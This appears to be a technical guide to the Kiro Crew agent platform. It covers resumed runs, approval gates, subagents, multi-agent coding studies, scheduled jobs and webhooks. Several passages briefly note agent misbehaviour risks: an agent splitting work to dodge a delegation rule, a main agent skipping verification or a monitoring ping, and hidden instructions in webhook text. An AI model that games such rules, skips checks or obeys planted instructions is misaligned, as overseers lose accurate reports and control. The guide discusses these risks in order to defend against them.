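A developer can pause a run from the dashboard or from Slack. When the run resumes, it keeps the steps that have passed and restarts any unfinished step from the beginning. Running the same spec again in a terminal also continues from the saved progress, unless the developer adds `--fresh` to start over.

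Kiro's notes for the first public version said that a run "resumes where it stopped" after a crash. The September documentation makes a weaker claim. The Task Runner records each step before starting it, so after an unexpected restart it can identify which steps had begun, but not always what they had done.

What happens next depends on git:

- A run with its own worktree resumes automatically and gives each unfinished step a new attempt.
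- A run without a worktree, or some other guarantee that repeating a step is safe, reopens as paused. It carries a notice about unknown side effects, and the developer should check for them before resuming from the Tasks page.

The notice exists because repeating some actions does harm. For example, if a step emails 500 customers and the computer loses power halfway through, repeating the step would send some of them a second copy.

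But a worktree doesn't remove this danger, because git can restore only files. If a step in a git repository adds 1,000 accounts to a shared test database and then crashes, the Task Runner may resume by itself and add them again. The developer can write the step's script so that a second run has no effect, for instance by checking whether an account exists before creating it. Otherwise the step should wait for a person.

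### Forced approval and time limits

A forced approval gate makes the Task Runner wait for a person's decision before it starts a particular step. The developer marks the step with `force_approval: true` in the spec, as in step 5 of the example migration. When the run reaches that step, the dashboard shows buttons to approve or deny it. The gate applies even in "YOLO mode", which otherwise approves everything automatically. Kiro recommends gates for deploying, deleting and publishing.

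The approval gate comes at the start of a step, even if the dangerous command comes later in that step. If "move the write endpoints and deploy them" is a single step, the developer has to approve the deployment before the code exists, so deployment should be its own step after the tests. Since a model turns the spec into the final plan, the developer should also check that the plan still keeps the risky action in a separate step.

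Each run has a separate setting for ordinary tool calls, `auto_approve`. It is off by default, so a tool that needs permission can hold up an overnight run. When it is on, the Task Runner approves these requests itself, but the deny rules and the blocks on sensitive files still apply.

Automatic approval expires after up to six hours, but each call that the Task Runner approves extends the period, so a busy run can keep its permission for up to 24 hours. If a developer turns the setting on at 6 pm on Friday, it ends by 6 pm on Saturday, even if the agent is in the middle of a step. Somebody will have to renew the permission for a run that needs the whole weekend.

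It is unclear how `auto_approve` combines with the general approval level, which was Automatic by default in October. A new installation might approve everything in a run even with `auto_approve` off. In Kiro's LTS edition, an overnight run may first need an administrator's rule allowing automatic approval. The simplest way to check is to watch the first step and see whether the run pauses for approval.

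## Dividing work among several agents

The Task Runner divides a project according to a plan. In an ordinary chat, the main agent (the one the developer is talking to) can divide the work as it goes along by starting subagents. The developer can trigger this with a request such as "In parallel, run this test in 6 languages", an example from Kiro's subagent documentation of 30 September 2026. The main agent may also start subagents without being asked.

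### From the job description to the result

1. The main agent writes a message for each subagent that describes its job.
2. Kiro Crew saves the jobs in a queue on disk and starts as many as the computer can handle. Jobs still in the queue survive a restart of the Gateway.
3. Each subagent opens its own session. Kiro Crew adds the user's stored preferences, lessons and project context to the job description.
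4. The subagent works in the usual loop of model replies and tool calls. The dashboard's Activity panel shows its task, its status and how long it has been running.
5. When a subagent finishes, Kiro Crew adds the result to the main conversation, and the main agent summarises it in its next reply. Results arrive one at a time, so the first can be useful while other subagents are still working.

A subagent can't see the main conversation, so its job description matters a great deal. For example, a developer may have told the main agent that nobody should touch the billing module because a colleague is rewriting it. The subagents get this information only if the main agent passes it on or an earlier session stored it. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes an alternative in Claude Code, a "forked" subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork avoids such gaps but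 loses the benefit of a clean start.

If a subagent's output is long, the main conversation receives only a summary. The full transcript is in the Activity panel, but Kiro Crew deletes it about an hour after delivering the result. For overnight work, it is safer to ask each subagent to save its findings in a file.

Subagents follow the main session's approval setting. With Autopilot off, Kiro Crew asks in the dashboard before running a tool call that needs approval. On a channel where nobody can answer, it refuses the call by default.

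The Activity panel also has buttons to stop a subagent and to retry one that has failed. Stopping a subagent keeps its partial output. A retry starts from the beginning with the same job description, so if the description caused the failure, the developer should instead ask the main agent for a new attempt that includes what the first one found.

### Limits on time and number

Each subagent can run for up to three hours and make up to 1,000 tool calls. Kiro's October configuration reference lists the settings for these limits as `agent.subagent_timeout_secs` and `agent.subagent_max_turns`. Users can lower the tool call limit but can't raise it above 1,000.

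Kiro Crew limits how many subagents run at once based on the computer's available memory and processor capacity, and the user can set a lower limit. Twelve jobs might therefore run together on a large server but in several batches on a laptop.

The main agent can look up the current cap with the `resource_status` tool before it starts a large batch. This doesn't reserve any capacity, so another session may use it first. When memory runs short, Kiro Crew doesn't start another subagent. Kiro advises agents to do less at once in that case instead of repeating the request.

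Kiro Crew marks a subagent as "stalled" when it stops producing output, but leaves it running because it may be in the middle of a long test. The user has to decide whether to stop it.

### Why Kiro Crew refuses a lone subagent

Giving one job to one subagent usually gains nothing. The main agent has to explain the job, wait for the answer and read it, and the subagent has to rediscover anything the explanation left out. If the main agent has nothing else to do while it waits, no work happens in parallel to make up for the delay.

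Kiro Crew therefore refuses to start a single subagent unless the main agent names a different agent, model or Crew for the job, or gives one of five reasons:

- `parent_parallel`: the main agent has separate work ready to do while the subagent runs.
- `bulk_data`: a large input, such as a huge log file, needs condensing outside the main conversation.
- `fresh_context`: an independent review or an attempt to reproduce a bug should not start from the main agent's assumptions.
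- `specialist`: the subagent has an ability that the main agent lacks.
- `user_requested`: the user explicitly asked for a separate worker.

The "different agent" exception suits custom agents, which users can set up with their own instructions, model and tools. Kiro's example is a reviewer that can read files but not change them. The "different model" exception applies only if the main agent names a model. The setting `auto` doesn't count, presumably because it might pick the same model.

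The rule relies on the main agent giving accurate reasons. When a reason depends on the context, Kiro Crew prompts it for details and keeps them in the run's record, but only as "the model's claim". The rule also applies only to single jobs, so an agent could probably avoid it by needlessly splitting a small job in two.

### Scripted workflows

When subagents start from a chat, the main agent decides at each turn what happens next. A workflow fixes the order in a Python script instead. Kiro's workflow guide of 18 November describes three patterns:

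- In a fan-out, many agents do the same step on different inputs, such as reviewing every changed file in a pull request.
- In a pipeline, each stage works on the output of the one before. One agent might write a draft, another criticise it and a third rewrite it.
- In judge-and-verify, one agent produces a result and a separate agent checks it, for example by comparing a bug fix with the spec.

A script can combine these patterns. In one of Kiro's examples, agents work in parallel to summarise all the files in a documentation folder, then another agent merges the summaries into an index. The developer usually describes the goal, lets the agent write the script, and reads it before running it. The `/workflow` command can rerun a saved workflow from any session. An optional app, enabled with `kirocrew app enable workflows`, checks a script before any agent starts work.

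Anthropic, which offers similar scripts in Claude Code, recommends them when a job is too large for one context, when a check must run every time, or when the script is worth keeping. The guaranteed check is probably the best reason to use a script for code, because a script always runs its judging stage, while a main agent told to verify its work may skip that step.

Since version 0.13.0, each agent step in a workflow can use its own backend, so Claude Code could judge a change that Codex wrote. This may help if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

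### Subagents and agent teams

Kiro Crew's subagents report to the agent that started them. Claude Code has agent teams, in which a lead agent starts other sessions that can message each other directly. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, these teams are experimental and off by default.

| | Kiro Crew subagents | Claude Code agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who hands out the work | The main agent | The lead, or the teammates themselves by claiming jobs from a shared list |
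| Where findings go | To the main agent | To the lead or any teammate |
| How long a worker stays | Until its job is done | Until it shuts down or the lead's session ends |
| Whom the user can instruct | The main agent | The lead or any teammate |

Each agent in an agent team has a mailbox, a file on disk where the others leave messages. Claude Code locks the job list while one agent claims a job, so that two cannot claim the same one. A job that depends on another cannot be claimed until that one is complete.

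Direct messages are useful when one agent finds something that changes another's work. If the agent writing a payment service renames a field, it can immediately message the agent writing the checkout page. With Kiro Crew's subagents, the message has to go through the main agent, which may not pass it on until one of them has finished. But every message adds to the receiving agent's context. Anthropic says teams use significantly more tokens than one session, and recommends a single session or subagents for sequential work, edits to the same file and jobs with many dependencies. Teammates also don't get separate worktrees, so the lead has to give each one its own files.

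Kiro Crew and Claude Code overlap more than the table shows. Kiro Crew has a built-in agent called the conductor, which splits a large goal into parts, opens a full session for each and checks the results before deciding what to do next. It sends messages to other sessions with a tool called `session_send`, which users can also use to build their own arrangements. In Claude Code, named subagents can also message each other.

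Kiro Crew users who choose Claude Code as the backend may not get agent teams, because Claude Code starts teammates only in interactive sessions, not when another program runs it in the background.

Research gives little reason to prefer one design over the other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each arrangement had the same total computing budget. Agents that reported to a coordinator succeeded 46.3% of the time, agents that debated each other 47.7%, and a single agent 46.6%.

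Messaging did not make up for a poor division of work in *CooperBench* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can work as a pair. Two agents were each given one feature to add to the same code. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded only 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent that wrote both features. The pairs had to fit together two changes in closely related code, the kind of work Anthropic advises against giving to a team.

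### How much subagents improve the result

The best recent comparison is *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), in which OpenAI's Codex built whole programs, either as a single agent or with permission to start up to 20 subagents. On the ProgramBench tasks, the agent had to recreate an existing program and could run the original for comparison. On the NL2Repo tasks, it had to build a Python library from only a written description. Hidden tests measured the results. Each row of the table covers 30 randomly chosen tasks.

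| Model and tasks | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost compared with one agent | Average time, one agent → with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times | 27 → 19 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times | 39 → 40 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times | 18 → 24 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times | 61 → 52 minutes |

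Subagents improved every average a little, at about three times the cost. More than half of the largest gain, 4.7 points, came from one task on which the single agent did very badly. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a developer who tries subagents once and gets a better program can't tell whether the subagents were the reason.

The researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5.5. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, and the gain came from the hard tasks. On ten NL2Repo tasks, subagents did not improve the results.

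For small repairs, subagents can make the result worse. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without subagents on 354 tasks in three products, Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). On the 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes one problem in an existing repository, Codex solved 71% either way. Claude Code fell from 83% to 59% with subagents, and Kimi Code from 77% to 59%. Claude Code's main agent wrote a workflow script for each task to run its subagents, which is a lot of setup for a small fix.

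The results were better on LoopsBench, which had the longest tasks in the study. Claude Code improved from 7.1% to 21.4% and Codex from 21.4% to 25%, while Kimi Code stayed at 25%. But there were only 28 tasks, so Claude Code's gain was four tasks and Codex's was one.

Subagents seldom saved time in this study either. The average run took longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark, and the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. In the 366 cases where the same task was solved both with and without subagents, the run with subagents was at least 20% faster in only 46.

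Other comparisons are similarly mixed:

- In code review, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, found that one agent did about as well as several specialists, and sometimes better. This is a reason to doubt the value of separate reviewers for security, style and speed. It says less about giving each reviewer different files.
- For drug-discovery code, *DrugCoding* (2026) reports average scores of 97.35% with several agents and 96.79% with one. Several agents did better with four models and worse with three.
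- Hsu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCollab*, report that their two-agent setup beat Codex CLI and Claude Code. They were comparing different programs, so the second agent may not be what made the difference.

### Which jobs benefit

In the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, the benefit of using several agents depended heavily on the type of task. On financial research, agents working under a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one could read company filings while another read the news. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every multi-agent arrangement did at least 39% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

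The researchers also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It's better not to apply this rule to coding, because their software tests used only 20 tasks for each setup and the statistical evidence for the rule weakened under their own stricter checks. Opus 5.5 later gained from subagents even though it already passed about 90% of the tests alone, though the share of tests passed is not quite the same measure as the success rate in the rule.

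Lyu and colleagues studied why subagents help on hard programming tasks and found three likely reasons. A single agent can partly achieve the same benefit in each case.

Single agents tended to stop too early. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. Adding a one-sentence instruction for a single agent to explore the original program thoroughly before writing code raised the average by 6.7 points, for a much smaller increase in cost. The median gain from the instruction was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the average gain. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already checks its work for longer, subagents added 2.8 points and the instruction didn't help.

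This trick needs a working original to compare with, such as the old Node.js service in the earlier example of moving to Go, so it can't be used for a new feature. When the researchers instead told a single agent to check every example in a written specification, its score fell on all four tasks they tried.

Long conversations also slowed the agents down. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, the researchers either let it continue or cleared its conversation every three hours and let it carry on from the code. The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons but finished clearly higher in only one. Kiro Crew's Task Runner starts each step in a new session, so it should offer some of this benefit without parallel subagents.

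Finally, several agents tended to divide code into smaller, more separate parts. The evidence that this raised the score is weaker, because the researchers observed the difference but didn't test its effect separately on most tasks.

A developer could also use cheaper models for the subagents, but the kind of work they get matters. In Lyu and colleagues' main comparison, using the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the subagents' work led to lower scores and higher costs than using a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent. *Delegent* (2026) proposes a narrower role. Its instructions tell a strong model to make all code changes itself and use cheap subagents to find relevant code, reproduce bugs and run tests. They also limit each report to 150 words and warn the main agent to check any fact its fix depends on.

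### Large builds

In 2026, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents could check their results against GCC, an established compiler, but most new projects have no existing program to compare with.

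Lyu and colleagues provide a better test of whether parallel work is worth the money, because they also gave the same project to a single agent. The task was to recreate delta, a program that displays changes to code. An agent with up to 20 subagents at a time worked for 8.5 hours and cost $1,201, while the single agent worked for 20 hours and cost $260. The version with subagents passed 154 more tests (16.2 percentage points), and it was still ahead when the researchers compared the two at equal cost.

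On another project, a compiler for the Solidity programming language, the version with subagents finished 20.4 points behind. It cost less, $73 compared with $128, but it was also behind at equal cost. Part of the reason was an edit in which the main agent added a check that rejected a piece of text followed by a line break, which occurs after every import statement. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the problem.

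Claude Opus 5.5 did well on the same project, reaching 91.5% with subagents and 81.3% alone. One run of each is too few to show that Opus coordinates better, but the results do show the risk of generalising from one impressive build.

### How parallel work fails

Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs with subagents and found coordination problems in 650, including some that passed all their tests. A third of the 804 problems involved shared files or other shared resources, most often agents overwriting each other's work. Another 19% involved using up the time on too many subagents, and 16% involved ending subagents before they finished. Incomplete job descriptions caused only 3%.

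A sensible division of work can still fail, as it did in one run where Kimi Code had 40 minutes to recreate seqtk, a tool for working with genetic sequences. After about 17 minutes, the main agent had written the common code and assigned 22 of the tool's commands to 20 subagents to write. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming that they had two hours. Two reported back in time, but the main agent did not use their results. When the 40 minutes ran out, some commands were missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

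Earlier systems had a different mix of problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent frameworks. About 42% of the failures came from the specification or system design, such as unclear roles, and 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or not sharing information. Most of the rest came from poor checking. They also found that better prompts weren't enough to fix these failures. The two studies use different categories, so their percentages aren't evidence that communication has improved.

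More agents also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

### What applies to Kiro Crew

None of these researchers tested Kiro Crew or Kiro's own agents. Codex and Claude Code can run under Kiro Crew, but the studies used those products' built-in subagents, with different rules for starting them.

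| Study | Models | Value as a guide to Kiro Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | The best guide to large programs, because the models are recent |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Good for the kinds of failure, less so for how often they happen |
| Kim and colleagues | Models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Useful for the contrast between separable and sequential work, but too old for exact figures |
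| *CooperBench* | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A warning about closely related changes, though newer models may do better |

Kiro's subagents can almost certainly overwrite each other's files too, since Kiro doesn't guarantee each one a separate copy of the code. Before several subagents edit a project, the developer should have the main agent assign each file to only one subagent or give each subagent its own worktree.

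The seqtk failure is less likely to happen in the same form because Kiro Crew delivers each result as it arrives. It could still happen if a developer needs an answer in 40 minutes and the main agent plans for the three-hour limit. Stating the deadline in the request is an easy precaution.

Newer models could strengthen or weaken the case for dividing work. They may coordinate better, but they also leave less for subagents to improve. On Lyu and colleagues' hard tasks, the average gain from subagents shrank with each new GPT Sol model.

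### Illustrative example: twelve checks and six edits

A team with twelve packages has upgraded a date library and wants to know whether the packages still work. Checking each package takes ten minutes and ten calls to the model, and adds 20,000 tokens of code and test output to the conversation. Every new session begins with 15,000 tokens of background, such as the project's instructions.

A job made up of twelve ten-minute tasks takes one agent 120 minutes. If the computer can run six subagents at once, they finish the tasks in two rounds of ten minutes. If the main agent needs another five minutes to hand out the work and combine the results, the whole job takes 25 minutes.

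The second job changes prices from decimal numbers to whole cents in six edits, each of which depends on the one before. The agent has to change the database first, then the code that reads it, the discount rules, the API, the checkout page and finally the tests. Each edit takes ten minutes and ten model calls and adds 5,000 tokens.

A single agent finishes the chain in 60 minutes. If a new subagent makes each edit, each one has to wait for the previous subagent to finish, then spend five minutes and five model calls reading the earlier changes. The main agent's part adds another five minutes, bringing the total to 90 minutes.

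| | Time | Sessions that load the background | Tokens the model processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve checks, one agent | 120 minutes | 1 | 16.1 million |
| Twelve checks, six subagents at a time | 25 minutes | 12 | 2.9 million |
| Six edits, one agent | 60 minutes | 1 | 1.8 million |
| Six edits, a new subagent for each | 90 minutes | 6 | 2.3 million |

The token counts leave out the main agent's calls when it uses subagents. The counts are high because the model processes the whole conversation again at every call. By the twelfth check, the single agent's conversation includes the output of the first eleven, none of which it needs. Separate sessions avoid this, even though they load the background twelve times. The difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens, since providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. One agent could also save these tokens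 by starting a new session for each package, but it would still take two hours.

Real subagents often use more tokens than one agent because they investigate the same things or check each other's work. The twelve checks avoid most of this, as long as the packages' tests don't share a database.

The chain has no such advantage. Starting all six subagents together would save time only if each guessed correctly what the others were doing. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a subagent returned file permissions as a number, while the one writing the tests expected text such as "755". This and similar mismatches caused nine tests to fail. Kiro Crew's rule against lone subagents should discourage the slower option of running them one after another, since each edit would be a single job with no accepted reason for using a subagent.

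The developer can make part of the chain parallel by settling the details first. If the main agent writes down the new field's name, its type and how to round half a cent, subagents can work on the discount rules, the checkout page and the tests at the same time. The main agent then has to test a complete purchase, because parts that are correct on their own can still fail to work together.

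## Starting work on a schedule or an event

Long tasks and subagents usually start when somebody asks for them, but Kiro Crew can also start work at a set time, when something changes or when another program calls it. Kiro's *Cron & scheduling*, as updated on 11 November 2026, describes four ways to set this up.

| | What starts a run | Where it runs | When it ends for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | A set time or interval | A session of its own | When the user removes it |
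| Heartbeat | A check every 60 seconds | In the background | When the condition comes true or the user removes it |
| Webhook | A message from another program | A session started for the message | When the user revokes the other program's access |
| Autonudge | A timer in an idle chat | The open chat | When the user stops it or takes over the chat |

### Choosing among the four

A scheduled job is best when the time matters more than what has happened, as with a morning summary. To react to an event, a developer should use a webhook if the other system can send one and reach the Gateway, and a heartbeat if it can't. Autonudge suits a short wait that depends on the current conversation, such as watching a deployment the agent and developer have just been discussing.

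The difficulty with webhooks is often reaching the Gateway. Kiro's sample webhook is sent from the same machine as the Gateway, but a build service on the internet would need a tunnel or a private network to reach it. A heartbeat avoids this problem because the agent contacts the build service instead.

Kiro Crew keeps heartbeats in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, reads it every 60 seconds and runs all the checks in parallel. If a check fails, Kiro Crew tries again a minute later. If a check succeeds, it removes that heartbeat from the file, so a developer who asks to hear about comments on a pull request may get the first few and nothing after that. It's worth testing this with two comments some minutes apart.

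A heartbeat checks for a change 1,440 times a day, which is polling, although Kiro's product page says heartbeats keep an agent informed "without polling". For an event that may be days away, an hourly scheduled job makes far fewer checks and should cost less. The same page shows another setting called "Heartbeat" that works differently. It is for Kiro's bots, which are named agents with their own memory and a standing responsibility, and in Kiro's example it runs every four hours, up to six times a day.

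Before another system can start an agent through a webhook, the developer must turn on webhooks under Settings → Developer → Feature Previews and create an access token for each system. Kiro Crew allows up to 20 tokens and shows each one only once. The other system then sends a short message such as "Build failed. Summarize what went wrong." Up to six webhook sessions can run at once, each for 10 minutes by default and about an hour at most. The settings page also lists rejected calls, so the developer can check there if a build fails and no agent starts. Text from outsiders in the message can contain hidden instructions, like any other text the agent reads.

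Autonudge repeats the developer's instructions to the agent whenever the chat has been idle for a set time, such as five minutes. It works in the dashboard, Slack threads and Discord direct messages. Because the instructions go to the same chat, the agent already has the context, such as which deployment to check and what has gone wrong so far, but every check makes the conversation longer. According to Kiro, sessions close after 60 minutes of inactivity by default, so a longer interval may not work and is worth testing first.

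### A weekday summary of open pull requests

Suppose a developer in New York wants a list of open pull requests at 9 a.m. every working day. Asking for it in chat is enough, because the agent can create the job itself. A terminal command makes each choice visible:

```bash
kirocrew cron add "pr-summary" \
  "List the open pull requests in example/shop. Give the title, \
author and age of each, and whether its tests pass. Put those \
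waiting for my review first. Do not change anything. \
If none are open, say so." \
  --cron "0 9 * * 1-5" \
  --timezone "America/New_York" \
  --timeout-secs 600 \
  --no-persistent-session \
  --auto-pause-after 3
```

The settings do the following:

- `"0 9 * * 1-5"` is the schedule in the notation of cron, an old Unix program for running commands at set times. Its five fields are minute 0, hour 9, any day of the month, any month, and Monday to Friday.
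- `--timezone` names a place, so the job stays at 9 a.m. when the clocks change. Without it, Kiro Crew uses the time zone in its general settings, or UTC if there isn't one. In New York, 9:00 UTC is 4 a.m. in winter and 5 a.m. in summer.
- `--timeout-secs 600` ends a run after 10 minutes. The default is 30 minutes and the maximum is 24 hours. A summary that takes longer than 10 minutes has probably got stuck.
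- `--no-persistent-session` starts a new session every day. By default, a job reuses one session, and yesterday's list could lead the agent to include a pull request that somebody has since merged.
- `--auto-pause-after 3` pauses the job after three failures in a row. Kiro Crew retries a failed job after a wait, so all three failures could happen on one morning, perhaps because GitHub is down. The job then stays paused until somebody resumes it.

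Kiro Crew posts the summary to the dashboard and, if the developer has connected Slack, sends it there as a direct message. To send it to a team channel, the developer adds a marker such as `<!-- deliver:C0123CHANNEL -->` to the prompt. Kiro Crew delays each job by a small random amount so that many jobs don't start together. The delay doesn't matter for this summary, but `--strict-schedule` turns it off for jobs that must start at an exact minute.

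The last sentence of the prompt goes against Kiro's advice for scheduled tasks in Kiro Web. Kiro's example, a daily changelog, ends with an instruction to do nothing if nobody has merged anything, which avoids empty pull requests. But with a summary, if the agent reports even on quiet days, the developer knows that a morning without a message means something has broken.

Before relying on the job, the developer can run it immediately with `kirocrew cron trigger` and the job's ID. They can also list holidays to skip with `--skip-dates`, for example `"2026-12-25,2027-01-01"`.

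### Jobs that need no model

A job should be a plain script when someone can specify in advance exactly what it should check and report. One of Kiro's examples runs `df -h /` every ten minutes to show free disk space. Using a model for this would add cost and a chance of error without improving the result.

The pull request summary is a borderline case for using a model. A script could fetch the titles, authors, ages and test results and format them the same way every day. A model becomes useful if the developer also wants a sentence on what each change does, or an opinion on which one looks risky.

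Kiro Crew has two kinds of job that run without a model. A command job runs one line in the shell, and a script job runs a function from a file in `~/.kiro/crew/crons/`. Command jobs are more restricted and can't use loops, commands nested inside other commands or several other shell features. Kiro Crew checks the line when the user saves it and before every run, so an upgrade with stricter rules can make a working job fail every time until somebody edits it. According to Kiro, command jobs run on systems whose basic shell is Bash, such as Amazon Linux and Fedora. Ubuntu uses a different shell, so a script job is safer there.

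### Keeping context from one run to the next

A job should keep its session when a later run needs the reasoning from an earlier one. For example, an agent that spends ten minutes every night on a test that fails at random should have access to the explanations it ruled out the night before. A job that uses only the current state, such as the summary or a disk check, should start a new session each time.

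By default, Kiro Crew starts summarising a long-lived session when it reaches 70% of the context limit, so the session can't be relied on to keep exact facts. For longer work, Kiro provides a ledger where an agent can record its goal, its next step and the approaches it has rejected, then read them back in a later check.

Some jobs need only one fact from the previous run. For example, to summarize only the pull requests opened since the last summary, a job can save the time of its last successful run in a file and start from there. This is safer than asking for "the last 24 hours", which would leave a day out of Wednesday's summary if Tuesday's run is missed, and would omit most of the weekend every Monday.

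### Missed, repeated and silent runs

The developer gets no message about most failures, but can tell them apart in the Logs tab on the Schedule page. The tab shows each run's start time and its status, which is OK, Error, Timeout or Cancelled.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No message and no entry in the log | The Gateway was down, the laptop was asleep, or someone started the Gateway with `--no-crons` | Run the job by hand, then move it to a machine that stays on |
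| No message, and the job shows as paused | Too many failures in a row | Fix the cause, then use `kirocrew cron resume` |
| No message, and the run shows Error or Timeout | The task itself failed | Open the run and read its output |
| No message, but the run shows OK | The result went elsewhere, or the job has the `--silent` option | Check the dashboard notifications and the delivery settings |
| A message at the wrong hour | The wrong time zone | Set `--timezone` on the job |
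| The same action twice, around a restart | The Gateway stopped during a run | Check the outside system before running the job again |

A missing time zone is easy to overlook because the Schedule page shows each job's next run in the job's own zone, which defaults to UTC. If a developer in New York schedules a job for 9:00 local time but doesn't set the zone, the page still lists it for 9:00, though it will run at 9:00 UTC.

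Clock changes can disrupt a schedule even when its time zone is correct. Latent Operator's *When Your Agent's Alarm Clock Breaks*, an anonymous blog post, describes a case with another agent scheduler. Two days after the clocks had gone forward, jobs due at 7 a.m. US Central time ran at 7 p.m. the day before. The scheduler hadn't restarted, and its record of the next run was correct. The case is a reason to check Kiro Crew's first few runs after a clock change, though it isn't evidence that Kiro Crew has the same fault.

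A failed or timed-out run has an "Ask the agent" button, which opens a new chat with the run's details and the last 4,000 characters of its output. The agent can then investigate, but the button doesn't rerun the job.

An outside monitor can alert the owner when a job doesn't finish on time, even if nobody checks the page or the Gateway has stopped and can't send a warning. In Forge, Laravel's server management service, a scheduled job contacts a given web address as its last step, and Forge alerts the owner if the contact doesn't come in time. A Kiro Crew job could do the same with any similar monitor that runs on another machine. It is better to make the contact from a script, because a model might skip the step or carry it out even after the work has failed.

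Jobs that start the Task Runner are harder to follow because Kiro Crew hides their runs from the dashboard's Tasks page to keep the list short. A developer would normally use that page to find a run that has paused with a question.

Users outside Amazon have published little about how such jobs perform. In a set of slides, a presenter at the Japanese software company NTT TechnoCross lists scheduled jobs among Kiro Crew's strengths and calls the program "currently the strongest fit" for their own daily work, but also warns that it gives agents substantial power. The slides don't report how often the jobs fail.

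### Making a repeated action harmless

If the Gateway stops during a run, no finishing time is recorded, so Kiro Crew may treat the job as due again after the restart. Repeating the pull request summary would at worst send a second message, but repeating a job that posts release notes or charges customers can do real damage.

A job that keeps its own note of what it has done can still fail if it crashes between posting and writing the note. It will post a second time if it posts before writing the note, or never post if it writes the note first.

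The better record is in the system that receives the action. For example, a job that posts a weekly report as a GitHub issue can put "Week 49, 2026" in the title and search for that title before creating anything. If the job repeats, it finds the existing issue and stops. Two runs at the same moment could still both find nothing, so for payments it's safer to use a service that accepts a unique reference with each request and ignores a second request with the same reference.

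Some actions have the same result when repeated, such as setting a ticket's status to "stale". Adding a comment twice leaves two comments, so the job should set the status when either would work.

The same precautions help with webhooks, because many systems resend a message if they don't get a quick reply. Including the build number in the message lets the agent check whether it has already handled that build.

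### Approval when nobody is awake

A scheduled job runs in its own session, so turning on Autopilot in a chat doesn't turn it on for the job, even if the developer created the job in that chat. Kiro's stated reason for excluding scheduled jobs is that "recurring auto-approval is a bigger risk than a single interactive session".

The reasoning is sound because in a chat, the developer knows the task and can watch what happens. The same permission on a job that runs every weekday would cover about 260 runs a year, each with tickets, code and web pages that the developer hadn't seen when granting it. Autonudge, however, runs its checks in the chat itself, so they depend on that chat's approvals. If it loses approval partway through, it reports this instead of stopping silently.

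In practice, the general approval level matters more. Under Automatic, the documented default in October, a scheduled job should run all night without stopping for approval. Kiro's caution about recurring approval therefore mainly affects people who chose Interactive. For them, a request at 2 a.m. may go unanswered until the job reaches its 30-minute limit, and a few such nights could pause the job.

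Other agent tools decide in advance what happens when an unattended job needs approval. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has separate settings for how scheduled jobs and webhook sessions handle dangerous commands, and its sample configuration sets both to deny. When Mistral AI's coding agent Vibe runs from a script, it refuses every call that needs approval, since nobody can answer. If a job is refused overnight, the user at least has a clear error to find in the morning.

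A Kiro Crew user who wants to keep Interactive has several options for a night job:

- The job can stop before the risky step. An agent that fixes a failing test overnight can leave a pull request for the developer to merge in the morning.
- The developer can name particular MCP tools in an `autoApprove` list in `mcp.json`. According to Kiro, these tools skip the approval request, but they also skip Kiro Crew's deny rules, so the list should contain only tools that read data.
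- The preview feature in version 0.13.0 can send the request to a phone, which helps only if somebody is willing to wake up for it.

YOLO mode applies to scheduled jobs, but it also applies to every other session, which is far more than a single overnight job needs. In Kiro's LTS edition, administrators can decide whether scheduled jobs run.

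## What it remembers between sessions

Kiro Crew's memory is text that it saves on the Gateway's disk and adds to later prompts. The language model doesn't change. Some kinds of memory fade within weeks, while others last until somebody deletes them. The table combines Kiro's *Memory*, dated 4 August 2026, with Kiro's later guides to skills (25 September) and documents (9 November).

| Kind | What writes it | When an agent receives it | Where to inspect or delete it |
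|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, such as a favourite build tool | A background process, every 30 messages | At the start of a session | Settings → Memory, or `preferences.md` |
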